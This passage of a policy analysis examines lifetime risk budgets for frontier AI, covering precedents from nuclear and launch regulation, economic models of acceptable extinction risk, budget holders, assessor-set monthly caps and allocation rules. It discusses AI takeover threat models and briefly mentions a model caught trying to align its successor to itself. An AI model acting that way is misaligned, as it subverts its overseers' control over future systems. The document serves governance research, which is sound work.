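| Nuclear plants | Normally at most 1 in 100,000 a year added by one change | 1 in 10,000 a year for the plant | The owner, with the NRC checking | Only very small increases, until the owner lowers the risk |
| Commercial launches | 1 in 10,000 expected casualties per launch | None | The FAA checks each launch | Does not arise |
| Military test ranges | 1 in 10,000 per mission for the public | 3 in 1,000 a year, as a goal | The range commander | The commander may accept more and record why |
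| Radiation work | A yearly dose | A career dose, for NASA's astronauts | NASA | The astronaut flies no mission that would exceed it |
| 2020 US census | A share of the budget for each table | A total privacy loss | The Census Bureau | No new statistics unless the Bureau raises the total |
| Apple's early system | A daily privacy loss | None | Apple's software | Collection resumes the next day |

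### What made the totals workable

The totals in these fields are sums of quantities that can be measured or calculated. An instrument records an astronaut's dose, and the Census Bureau knows its privacy loss exactly because it designs the noise it adds to its statistics. Nuclear and launch risks are estimates, but engineers calculate them from data such as how often a type of pump fails or how many people live under a flight path.

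A yearly risk figure evidently doesn't require precise estimates, since the launch ranges keep one even though they know the risk of their launches only to within several orders of magnitude. They leave a margin for the uncertainty, and a holder of an AI budget could do the same. But frontier AI has no parts with a track record for loss of control, which might take up most of an AI budget.

In these fields, whoever keeps the total can also refuse individual acts. The NRC can reject a change, a range commander can hold a launch, and NASA can keep an astronaut on the ground. Each also controls nearly all the acts that count against its total. No other organisation can add risk to a reactor or publish tables from the Bureau's files. An AI company could keep a running total for its own models, as Apple could have done for its users, but the public is exposed to every developer's models, and nobody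 has the authority to refuse releases across all developers.

The largest change that the NRC normally considers uses a tenth of a plant's total, and a launch at the full limit uses a thirtieth of a range's annual limit. An error in one estimate therefore does limited damage, and refusing one launch does not stop the whole programme. In the same proportions, a 5% lifetime budget for AI would cap the risk of each release at about 0.5% or 0.17% respectively. Frontier releases are fewer than launches and may each carry a larger risk, so one bad estimate could take a nearly full budget over its limit.

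The totals in these other fields all leave a way to recover. A nuclear plant's owner can gain room by lowering the plant's risk, a range gets a new allowance each year, NASA recruits new astronauts, and the next census collects new answers. None of these totals forces an activity to end for good, which probably makes them easier to enforce. A lifetime budget for AI would not restore room used by risk already taken. Its holder could still recover room set aside for models in use by withdrawing them, because withdrawing a model ends most of the danger it would have posed later, much as a safety improvement reduces a reactor's future risk.

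Precedents are harder to find for the one-time risk of training or releasing a model. The totals for reactor changes, radiation doses and published tables count past acts that can still cause harm. The reactor changes are still in place, an old dose can still cause cancer, and nobody can withdraw a published table. Only the test ranges' yearly limit counts risk that is entirely over. A rocket that flew safely in January still uses up part of the year's allowance. For the public, that limit is the weakest of the totals because it is a goal that a range can miss without a waiver, and the count restarts every year.

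## Who would set the total and hold the budget

Like the risk totals for reactors and rocket ranges, a lifetime risk budget for AI would need a number and someone with the power to enforce it. Economists have asked how much risk the benefits of AI could justify, and their answers range from almost zero to nearly 50%.

### How much risk the benefits could justify

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner who decides for humanity whether to build AI that can do all economically valuable work. "P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction. Without such AI, the economy grows by 1.75% a year. With it, growth jumps to perhaps 30% a year, but there is a one-off probability p that the AI is misaligned and kills everyone at once. Extinction has a welfare of zero, so the planner is indifferent when (1 − p) × W₁ = W₀, which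 gives

p = 1 − W₀/W₁.

W₀ and W₁ are total future welfare without and with the AI. Each adds up the value people get from consumption in every future year, discounted at 3% a year. The result depends heavily on risk aversion, written θ (theta), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If θ is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same, however rich people already are. If θ is above 1, the value of consumption has an upper limit.

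With θ at 1, the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 45%. With θ at 1.5, it accepts at most 0.28%, which the paper's text misprints as 0.0028%. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most studies of individual behaviour find them, and they conclude that almost no extinction risk is worth taking. The economist Charles Jones had already found, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), that the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on attitudes to risk.

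The assumed level of current consumption matters almost as much. The model measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum that keeps a person alive, and its results fit a present level of about 47,000 times that minimum. Someone who consumes $20,000 a year would then need only 43 cents a year to survive. With θ at 1.5, people at that level already have 99.5% of the value that unlimited wealth could give them, so they have little reason to gamble. If people consumed 50 times the minimum, the same formula would give much higher figures.

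| Risk aversion (θ) | Largest risk accepted at 47,000 times the minimum | Largest risk accepted at 50 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

A cautious planner accepts far less risk than a bold one in both columns, but the 0.28% figure is fragile and also depends on the assumed growth rate. At the paper's level of consumption, if AI raised growth to 5% a year instead of 30%, the planner would accept a risk of 8.7% with θ at 1 and 0.11% with θ at 1.5.

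All these figures are break-even points. A planner who took a 45% risk on these terms would expect to be no better off than without the AI. The planner's choice is also now or never, whereas a real government could wait for safety research to lower the risk. So a sensible budget would be smaller than the break-even figure, perhaps much smaller.

### Who should choose the number

The planner in these models has a single attitude to risk, but people's attitudes differ. Growiec and Prettner think that a few political leaders or chief executives will probably make the decision, and that their careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. In the model, a leader with θ = 1 would accept a 45% risk on behalf of people with θ = 1.5, who would refuse anything above 0.28%. Growiec and Prettner also suggest that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than of everyone's, because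 after an ordinary death the next generation carries on.

Opinion polls offer little help in setting the total. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and estimated that 51% supported a pause on certain kinds of AI research and 25% opposed one. Someone who supports a pause might accept a total risk of 5% or refuse one of 0.01%. The poll is also old, and Rethink Priorities asked respondents how likely they thought extinction was, not how much risk of it they would accept.

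Koessler and colleagues considered regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and that companies have to show their products meet it. But the 166 experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. In another expert survey, described in Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, respondents commented that limits on intolerable risk might work only if legitimate third parties set them.

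These views are compatible if one body sets the total and another estimates how much of it each model uses. Choosing the total is a value judgement about how much danger to accept for how much benefit, so an elected legislature has the best claim to do it, after public consultation. Estimating a model's use of the total is technical work that assessors can do. If one agency did both, it could make an over-budget release fit by raising the total or lowering the estimate, whichever was easier.

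The total also has to cover the whole industry. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, observes that discussions of risk management often focus on individual companies' processes, although society accepts their combined risk.

### Dividing a total between developers

Hazards add up, so they are the natural unit for dividing a budget. A 5% total risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.0513. Split equally between five developers, that gives each about 0.0103, or a 1% risk for its whole trajectory. Each developer could make two releases at 0.5%, or ten at 0.1%, and would then have to stop. A total of 0.28% would give each of the five 0.056%, and a total of 45% would give each 11%.

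If each of the five developers instead set its own 5% budget without regard to the others and used it in full, the total risk would be 22.6%.

Dividing the total risk budget equally among companies would be simple but somewhat arbitrary. Dividing it in proportion to computing power would reward the companies that had already built the most, and dividing it by safety record would favour those with the longest history. Leaving it undivided would be worse, because each release would leave less for the other companies and give every company a reason to release first.

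### A developer or an industry body as holder

A single developer could adopt a lifetime risk budget immediately, without anyone's permission. Its risk officer would track how much of the budget remained, and its board would refuse any release whose risk exceeded that amount. But the board could change the rule when keeping it became expensive. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, with no outside rule to prevent it. ARI campaigns for federal regulation, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Anthropic's decision to drop its general pledge to pause fits the pattern.

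An industry body could hold the total for several developers. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model shows dangerous capabilities. In the first, each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, the developers agree to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they all use one auditor and pause if any company's model fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires them to run tests and to pause if a model fails.

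The version with a shared auditor would adapt most easily to a budget. The auditor could estimate every company's risk by the same method, deduct it from the company's share and announce when a share had run out. Members could enforce the limits through contracts under which a company would lose a deposit if it released a model after its share had run out. These contracts could conflict with competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products.

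The scheme fails when a company leaves or never joins. The AI Futures Project compares voluntary limits to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by breaking an agreement that benefits them all but may keep it for fear of later retaliation. Companies could reduce risk step by step if everyone trusted the assessments, but any frontier company could leave and restart the race.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system run jointly by public and private bodies. Such a system needs safeguards against a race to the bottom, because private overseers who compete for clients have a reason to be lenient. A risk budget would make the problem worse, since an overseer that underestimated risk would allow its client more releases.

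### A state as holder

A state can bind companies that would rather not take part. In ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), the US government sets binding standards on a fixed cycle, penalises companies that break them, and accredits and supervises private verifiers. In the final phase it assigns the verifiers, one for each kind of risk, so companies cannot choose a lenient one. It also receives confidential filings and publishes a yearly report on the whole industry. ARI does not propose a running total, but the government could use the filings to keep one and publish the balance in the yearly report.

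Penalties are a poor way to enforce a limit on catastrophe, because a fine works only if the company and the regulator both still exist afterwards. The state would have to act beforehand, by withholding permission to train, use or release a model. ARI would also let the government issue emergency orders, subject to prompt court review.

A state could go further and run frontier development itself, which would remove the need to divide the total. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes such a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. A dedicated team, separate from the people who manage the risks, would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. A board of technical experts, with authority granted by Congress, could block the project from training a new model or giving one wider permissions.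 Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

This is close to a complete budget holder, with an account, an accountant and a veto. It would fail if the government that most wanted the system also chose the board. A state that regulates private companies has a milder form of this conflict of interest, because its armed forces and intelligence agencies may want models that its regulator would refuse.

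### A monthly cap judged by outside assessors

The AI Futures Project has worked out how a state might limit risk directly. The cap is the last of its four options for slowing frontier AI, after a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, and limits on the models that companies may use for AI research. It calls the cap its best guess at the ideal rule, but also warns that a government would need more time to prepare it and might run it badly. The procedure has four steps:

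1. The government appoints several independent risk assessors and requires each company to give them the access its own employees have.
2. Each assessor estimates the risk that the company will incur over a specific future period. The estimate has to look ahead because nobody can learn from an extinction afterwards.
3. The government takes a weighted average of the estimates, with the same weights for every company.
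4. The company must keep the average below a limit, for example a 1% existential risk per month.

The way assessors' estimates are averaged can decide whether a company passes. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 3%. With equal weights the average is 1.2%, and the company breaks the limit. If the assessor with the highest estimate had a weight of 20% and the others 40% each, the average would be 0.84% and the company would pass. Using the same weights for every company stops a government from skewing the result against one of them, but the government could still choose weights or assessors that were lenient to all.

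The AI Futures Project derived the 1% figure from what it thinks the United States could achieve alone, not from a judgement that 1% is safe. Its example is the 18-month scenario that Gan's model borrows, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed. The group thinks the cap could lower this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. A 40% risk spread over three companies and 18 months is about 0.95% per company per month.

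The 1% is also an average. The AI Futures Project expects the early months to be less dangerous than the later ones, so the maximum for any month would have to be higher. If the maximum were 2% and all three companies reached it every month, the total would be 66%. A monthly limit therefore bounds the total only loosely, as Gan found for ceilings in general.

The total risk also depends heavily on the number of companies. If the companies' risks are independent and each stays at 1% a month, the totals are as follows.

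| Companies | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 17% | 26% |
| 3 | 30% | 42% | 60% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 78% |

To keep the total risk from five companies within 5% over 18 months, each company's limit would have to be about 0.057% per month, less than a seventeenth of the proposed limit. In Growiec and Prettner's model, only a planner with θ near 1 would accept a total risk of 40%. The AI Futures Project calls the proposed limit enormously high compared with aviation's, but thinks even 1% a month might be extremely hard to achieve.

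The proposal also has to say which event the probability refers to. An AI takeover could happen in stages, so the AI Futures Project considers late markers, such as a billion deaths, and early ones, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own data centre. It prefers early markers because a government could still respond, though people may find it harder to agree on them. More trajectories would reach an early marker than a late one, so a 5% budget is stricter if it refers to an early marker.

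The cap's main attraction is that, unlike a limit on computing power, it rewards anything that lowers risk. A company that caught a model trying to align its successor to itself could withdraw that model instead of just slowing down. Companies would also have a reason to agree on a safer kind of AI that ran ten times less efficiently, since this would lower each company's assessed risk.

The same reliance on judgement is the main weakness. Companies will press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use a biased assessment to punish a company it disliked. Such bias would be harder to prove than a false record of computing power. A monthly estimate may also miss effects that come later, such as a rival stealing a model. METR already assesses AI companies from the inside, but its report on several of them contains no numerical estimates of risk.

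One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's post argued that no existing US statute gives the government this power, and that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. A third pointed out that METR's deep access at Anthropic is voluntary, so a company could withdraw it just as an assessment became unfavorable. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right of entry. These are readers' comments, not legal opinions, but the access problem is hard to solve without a statute.

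The cap could become a lifetime budget with few changes. The assessors would make the same estimates, and the government would subtract each month's estimate from a balance instead of comparing it with a monthly limit.

### Companies as the unit of regulation

A lifetime risk budget has to belong to something that lasts longer than a single model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue, for other reasons, that frontier AI laws should apply to companies rather than models. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

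They chose spending because the usual trigger, the computation used in training, has become a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold in the California bill that the governor vetoed that September. Training computation is also hard to define. A regulator would have to decide, for example, whether to count failed training runs or the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

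Their approach largely avoids the need to define a release. A company would report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the models it was training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new system. A budget holder could deduct risk after each report or disclosure.

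Company accounts would also cover dangers that a list of models leaves out. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer with two models, a highly capable agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology and a weaker model that does. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the two together might not be. A thief might steal an algorithm that allowed a hostile state to build its own dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They contrast this with a drug, which usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory.

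They do not propose a limit on total risk, and they leave open whether the rules should require only disclosure or something like the constant inspection of nuclear plants. They also warn that if a law applied only to models with proven dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for such properties. A lifetime budget creates a similar incentive, because each danger a company discovers uses up part of its allowance. Whoever holds the budget could reduce this incentive by deducting more for a model that nobody has properly tested than for one with a known moderate risk.

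### Tradable risk

A 2016 proposal would have treated existential risk like carbon dioxide emissions. Each person then alive would receive an allowance, for example a risk of 10⁻¹⁵, and anyone planning a dangerous experiment would have to buy enough allowances to cover its risk. For a population of 7.4 billion, the total would be about 7 in a million. A seller would have to give up part of the allowance to cover the chance that the buyer broke the contract.

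Letting developers trade their risk budgets could make better use of a fixed total. Suppose two developers have a budget of 1% each. One can cheaply add safeguards that reduce its risk to 0.6%, and the other has a valuable medical model that would raise its risk to 1.4%. If the first sells its spare 0.4 percentage points to the second, the total stays at 2% and the public gets the medical model. Trading permits for a local pollutant can move the harm from one town to another, but that problem wouldn't arise with a global catastrophe, which would reach everyone whichever company caused it.

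The case for a shared cap is that small risks taken separately can add up to a large one. Someone might think a 1 in 1,000 risk of destroying the world is worth taking for a huge personal gain. If a thousand people each took such a risk independently, the chance that at least one of them would destroy the world would be about 63%.

Critics answered that carbon dioxide is easy to measure and each tonne does about the same damage, while nobody can measure a tiny probability of destroying the world. Supporters said an upper bound was enough, and that engineers use one to decide how many spare components a rocket needs. Critics replied that the worst danger is usually one that nobody thought to include in the model. They pointed to Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund that collapsed despite its founders' prize-winning mathematics.

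Another objection was that probabilities do not simply add. Adding the risks from seven rounds of Russian roulette, with a fresh spin of a six-chamber revolver each time, gives a 7/6 chance of dying, although the true chance is 72%. Measuring the allowances in hazard removes this problem. Each round has a hazard of 0.182, and the seven add up to 1.28, which corresponds to a 72% chance of dying.

Trading also increases the reward for underestimating risk. If the first developer's safeguards did nothing and its real risk stayed at 1%, selling the 0.4 points would raise the total to 2.4%. Without trading, an underestimate only helps a company that wants to make more releases itself. A rich company might also buy every allowance and use them all on a single model, so a market would still need a per-release threshold. Someone would also still have to choose the total amount of risk, because a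 market can only set its price.

### New entrants and mergers

If a regulator divides a 5% total equally between five companies and a sixth then reaches the frontier, giving the sixth a share of the same size would raise the total to 6%. With ten companies, the total would be almost 10%. Dividing the original 5% between six would cut each share to 0.85%, and any company that had already used 1% would be over its new limit despite having stayed within its original share.

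The regulator could instead keep a reserve from the beginning. It could divide the total into six parts, allocate five, and save the last for the newcomer. Newcomers could also buy allowances from established companies, but a reserve would still be useful because those companies might refuse to sell to keep a competitor out. The reserve could also cover companies too small to have accounts. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law, a developer that spent $900 million in a year would be outside the system, but its models would still add to the total.

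Mergers are easier to handle if the merged company inherits both companies' allowances and the risk they have already used. If one company has used 0.8% of its 1% and another has used 0.2%, the merged company should have about 1% left out of 2%. Giving it a fresh 2% would ignore the risk already used, and giving it a single 1% allowance would encourage companies to stay separate on paper. But a merged company could put the remaining 1% into one release, which neither company could have done alone.

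Under a monthly cap per company, by contrast, the possible total depends on the number of companies. If three companies merged and kept to the same 1% a month, the possible total over 18 months would fall from 42% to 17%. A company that split into three would triple its allowance. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the law already has ways to deal with such attempts to get around limits, including banking rules that treat firms under common control as one. They expect evasion to be especially obvious in AI because so few companies are at the frontier.

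If a company closes, its unused share could return to the reserve, but a buyer might acquire its models. The remaining risk from those models would then have to move to the buyer's account, since the risk comes from the models, whoever owns them.

### Open-weight models

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once its weights are available for anyone to download, so the risk from every later use has to be counted at release.

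Suppose a model carries a hazard of 0.01% a month. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and withdraws the model after a year, the total risk is 0.12%. If it publishes the weights and people use them for ten years at the same monthly rate, the risk is 1.2%, which is more than the 1% share from splitting a 5% total five ways. In practice the monthly rate would change. It could rise as users strip out the safeguards and attackers find better tools, or fall as society improves its defences and newer models replace the old one. A cautious budget holder would count the upper end of this range against the budget, because published copies can't be recalled.

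Other people can also train an open-weight model further, for example on dangerous biological data. A regulator could reasonably count the risk from changes that the original developer should have expected against that developer's budget, but it could not keep a budget for everyone with a copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that regulating large companies may not be enough once models well behind the frontier are dangerous. They argue that strict limits on who may possess or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

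They do support heavy investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient. Better defences would lower the hazard of every model in circulation, including those that nobody can withdraw. This may be the only way for a budget holder to recover budget that an open-weight release has used up.

### A rival state and an international agreement

No national regulator can limit the risk from another country's developers. If American companies kept their total to 5% while a rival state's programme carried an independent 20% risk, the world's risk would be 24%. A US regulator that tried to hold the world's total to 5% would have to block every American release and would still miss its target. A national budget can therefore cover only the developers that the state controls, although the regulator should consider how its decisions affect developers elsewhere.

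A country that slows its own AI development may lower a rival's risk as well as its own. The AI Futures Project estimates that US developers are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but that China would take around a year to catch up if US development stopped. Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and by using American algorithms, so a halt in the United States would slow them down too. A national limit would therefore be useful for perhaps a year.

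The AI Futures Project proposes basing the American risk target on what the country can achieve alone, tightening it if China introduces similar rules, and relaxing it if China speeds up. This is reasonable as a response to competition, but it makes the total depend on a rival's behaviour, as the competitor clauses in companies' safety frameworks do. If both countries followed such a rule, each could relax its limit because the other had done so.

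An international agreement could stop this. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Otto, 2025) recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Otto explains in *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (2025) that countries would pause AI when AI safety institutes, public bodies that evaluate advanced models, determined that its risks had become unacceptable. The institutes would judge the danger at the time rather than add up past risk, but they could keep a shared running total of risk if they agreed on how to estimate it.

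States would first have to divide the total. An equal split of 5% between two countries would give each about 2.5%, and five developers sharing one country's half equally would get about 0.5% each. The country with more advanced companies might want shares based on existing computing power, and the more populous one might want shares per person. Compliance would be harder to check between countries than within one because a government can conceal data centres that a company could not. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes developing hardware-based checks, such as devices that monitor network traffic, and looking for computing power outside the agreement.

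If states could make an agreement hold, it might provide years or even decades to improve risk estimates before anyone relied on them heavily. But the agreement could also collapse, and progress could then be very fast because the chips that the parties had kept from frontier development would be ready for use. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the parties be able to destroy one another's computing power in that event, so that neither would gain by breaking out.

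## How a budget could be spent across releases

Whoever holds a lifetime risk budget has to decide how much of it each release may use. A developer could spend a 5% budget on one release, split it across fifty, or use most of it on the last and most capable model in a series, and the total risk would be the same. But the division affects how much the developer pays for safety and which models it can release.

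### Four ways to divide a budget

Suppose a developer plans three releases, each more capable than the last, and has a total budget of 0.10 in cumulative hazard, which means a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. If the releases share the budget equally, each may use 0.033. This rule is easy to explain and hard to manipulate, but the developer has to fix the number of releases in advance, because a fourth would have no budget left.

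A budget can cover any number of releases if each may use a fixed fraction of what is left. If that fraction is half, the shares are 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, and the total never passes 0.10. But the first model gets the most, although it is probably the least dangerous, and the tenth gets less than 0.0001. If the fraction is a tenth, the first release gets 0.01 and the tenth still gets 0.0039.

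A holder can also keep a reserve for the most capable models, for example 0.07 for the third release, and split the other 0.03 equally among the other releases. One reason to plan for the end of a series is the AI Futures Project's argument that a slowdown is worth most late in development, when moving too fast is most dangerous and capable AIs can help with the safety work. The right moment to use the reserve is hard to recognise, since a company can always claim that its current model is the one the reserve was meant for.

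The fourth rule sets each release's share of the budget by how much it costs to make that release safer. Suppose safety work can halve a release's hazard any number of times, and each halving costs $100 million for the first release, $200 million for the second and $700 million for the third. These figures are invented, because nobody knows what a halving costs. The table compares the four rules.

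| Rule | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Extra safety cost | What the holder must know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 | $428 million | The number of releases |
| Half of what is left | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | $1.44 billion | Nothing |
| Reserve of 0.07 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.07 | $25 million | Which model will be the most capable |
| Shares by cost | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | None | How costs compare across releases |

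### Deriving the cheapest split

Write kᵢ for the cost of halving the hazard of release i, so that k is 1, 2 and 7 in units of $100 million. Bringing a release from its unprotected hazard uᵢ down to hᵢ costs

kᵢ × log₂(uᵢ / hᵢ).

The developer wants the lowest total cost with h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ = H. When release i is at hazard hᵢ, a small further cut costs kᵢ / (hᵢ × ln 2) per unit of hazard removed. If that figure were higher for one release than for another, the developer could save money by allowing slightly more hazard where cuts are expensive and slightly less where they are cheap, with the same total. At the cheapest split, kᵢ / hᵢ is therefore equal for every release, which gives

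hᵢ = H × kᵢ / (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ).

With H at 0.10 and k at 1, 2 and 7, the shares are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.07. These shares don't depend on the unprotected hazards, so a model that starts out very dangerous needs more halvings but doesn't get a larger share. The exception is a model whose unprotected hazard is already below its share. If the third model's unprotected hazard were only 0.04, the other two would divide the remaining 0.06 into 0.02 and 0.04.

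Under this rule, the model that is hardest to make safe gets 70% of the budget, which many people would find perverse. Any rule that spends the whole budget carries the same total risk, so this rule's only advantage is that it saves money. A budget holder who also dislikes large single risks can give up some of those savings. With a cap of 0.05 per release, the shares would be 0.017, 0.033 and 0.05, and safety would cost $119 million more.

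Two weaknesses are harder to fix. The formula assumes that all three releases will happen, so it can't be used to decide whether the third is worth 0.07. It also rewards a developer for claiming that its model is expensive to make safe.

### Charging a price for hazard

At the cheapest split, reducing hazard further costs the same for all three releases, at a rate of about $144 million per 0.01 of hazard. Suppose a regulator charges every release that rate for its hazard instead of assigning shares of the budget. Each developer will reduce its model's hazard until the next reduction would cost more than the charge it avoids. The three models will end up at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.07, the same hazards as in the cheapest split.

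A price on hazard gives developers no reason to exaggerate their costs, because they pay for whatever hazard they cause instead of receiving an allowance. It also makes them consider whether a release is worth its risk. The developer would owe about $1 billion for the third release on top of the cost of its safety work, and would drop the release if it expected to earn less. But earnings are only a rough guide to public benefit, so the developer of a profitable chatbot might be able to pay when the developer of a medical model could not. Payment would also be due before the release.

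The regulator also has to set the right price. If it underestimated the cost of safety by half, it would charge $72 million, the total hazard would be 0.20, and the chance of catastrophe 18.1%. A budget would keep the hazard at 0.10 and leave developers to bear the higher cost. Gan draws a similar contrast between rules for AI, following the economist Martin Weitzman's 1974 article on regulating by price or by quantity. A regulator could use both, with a price that rises whenever the budget runs down faster than planned and a firm stop when the budget is used up.

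Engineers who plan vehicle movements have already worked on this problem. A planner cannot rule out every accident, because a current or a sensor error may push a vehicle off course, but it can limit the probability of one. In *An Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, Ono and Williams (2008) divided that probability among the steps of a plan and tested the idea on an underwater vehicle choosing its depth. They developed it further the same year in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, using the example of a racing car. A planner can limit the chance that the car hits a wall at each instant, much like a per-release threshold, or the chance that it crashes anywhere between start and goal, much like a lifetime budget.

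The method begins with equal shares and finds the best route. It then moves risk from moments when the car is well clear of the walls to moments when the safety margin restricts the car, and plans again. Each round produces a plan at least as good as the one before, because a larger allowance never makes the best available route worse. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) also replaced the constant shares of earlier control methods with optimised ones. A budget holder could do the same by moving unused allowance from releases that are well below their share to releases whose limit is hard to meet.

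A price can also allocate risk among several vehicles. *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement* (Williams and Ono, 2009) describes a simulated market in which vehicles trade risk and the price is adjusted until demand matches the limit. With the three AI releases, a price of $100 million per 0.01 of risk would lead developers to use 0.144 in all, which exceeds the limit, and $200 million would lead them to use 0.072. Repeated adjustment would settle near $144 million. The vehicles' planner has a statistical model of the disturbances and can rely on the vehicles to follow its instructions, while an AI regulator has neither advantage.

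### Safety work that protects later models

The calculation above treats the safety work for each release as separate. In practice, research on monitoring one model may help with the next, so a developer can lower the hazard of future models before it builds them. Gan builds this into the economic model behind the paper on risk ceilings. A company divides its growing supply of computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces every later hazard:

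hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of everything that follows. Knowledge never wears out in the basic version of the model.

Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which 18 months of full-speed development carries a 75% risk and a monthly cap reduces that to 40%. To estimate how productive safety research is, Gan assumes that the 40% is the risk with a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual 5% of computing power. Under that assumption, each month of such research removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

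These inputs are judgments rather than measurements. The AI Futures Project offered its figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how hard AI alignment is. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. Both of Gan's papers discussed here are working papers. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, then checked the output.

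### Why a ceiling can conflict with a limit on delay

The regulator in Gan's model commits to a monthly ceiling of 0.0492 and a 12-month limit on delay, which leaves 30 months for development. The delay limit applies to every level of capability, so that a rival can never overtake.

Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The company therefore needs enough knowledge to halve that hazard 5.8 times. If it put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17.2 months. That fits within 30 months only if safety research is about as productive as Gan's fitted value implies. If it were half as productive, the minimum would be about 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

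The regulator has to choose its rule before it knows which case it is in. If it enforces the ceiling, the length of the delay is uncertain. In Gan's simulations, one way of enforcing the ceiling takes 12 months of delay at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 at a quarter. If the regulator instead fixes how companies divide their computing power, the dates are certain but the risk varies. A lifetime budget would face the same trade-off, because a tight total also requires safety knowledge that takes time to produce.

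### Learning first and then replaying development

Gan's way of keeping both promises is called "learn-then-replay". For 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and does not advance capability, while its computing power quadruples. It then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, a year late. Because it has four times as much computing power, it can reproduce that path with an eighth of the total instead of half. In the most cautious version, the other seven eighths go to safety research until development ends in month 30.

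This policy meets both promises as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. At 0.69 times that value, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and at the fitted value it falls to 2%. Below 0.57, no policy meets both promises, and between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't settle whether any policy does.

To get this reduction in risk, customers go without services for 30 months. They lose all of the value of the first two years of services and 13% of the value over five years. The five-year loss is that small only because services are worth far more in the later years, when computing power and models have improved. If development took 36 months at full speed, customers would lose 43% of the five-year value under the same policy. A version for the fitted productivity with a smaller loss spends 7.5 months on learning and leaves customers some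 computing power during the replay. Customers then lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the remaining risk is 8%.

The cautious policy would stay within a 5% lifetime budget at the fitted productivity but exceed it at a productivity of 0.69, although it meets the monthly ceiling in both cases.

Gan's results partly conflict with the AI Futures Project's advice to slow down late. If the productivity of safety research stays constant, a 12-month safety pause works best at the start, where it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Waiting helps only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and early knowledge goes out of date. When Gan assumes that productivity triples over the period and half the knowledge is lost, the best pause begins in month 9.2 and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. A company that waits may also exceed the ceiling before its pause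 begins.

The two views are easier to reconcile for the budget itself. In the replay, the company does much of its safety work early but incurs much of its hazard late, so a budget holder can keep a reserve for the most capable models and still insist on early safety research.

### Taking the computing power from customers

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra safety research should take computing power from customers or from capability research. The paper's regulator minimises cumulative hazard, the quantity that a lifetime budget caps, while limiting customers' losses to 11.5% of the services they would have received over an 18-month period, or about two months' worth.

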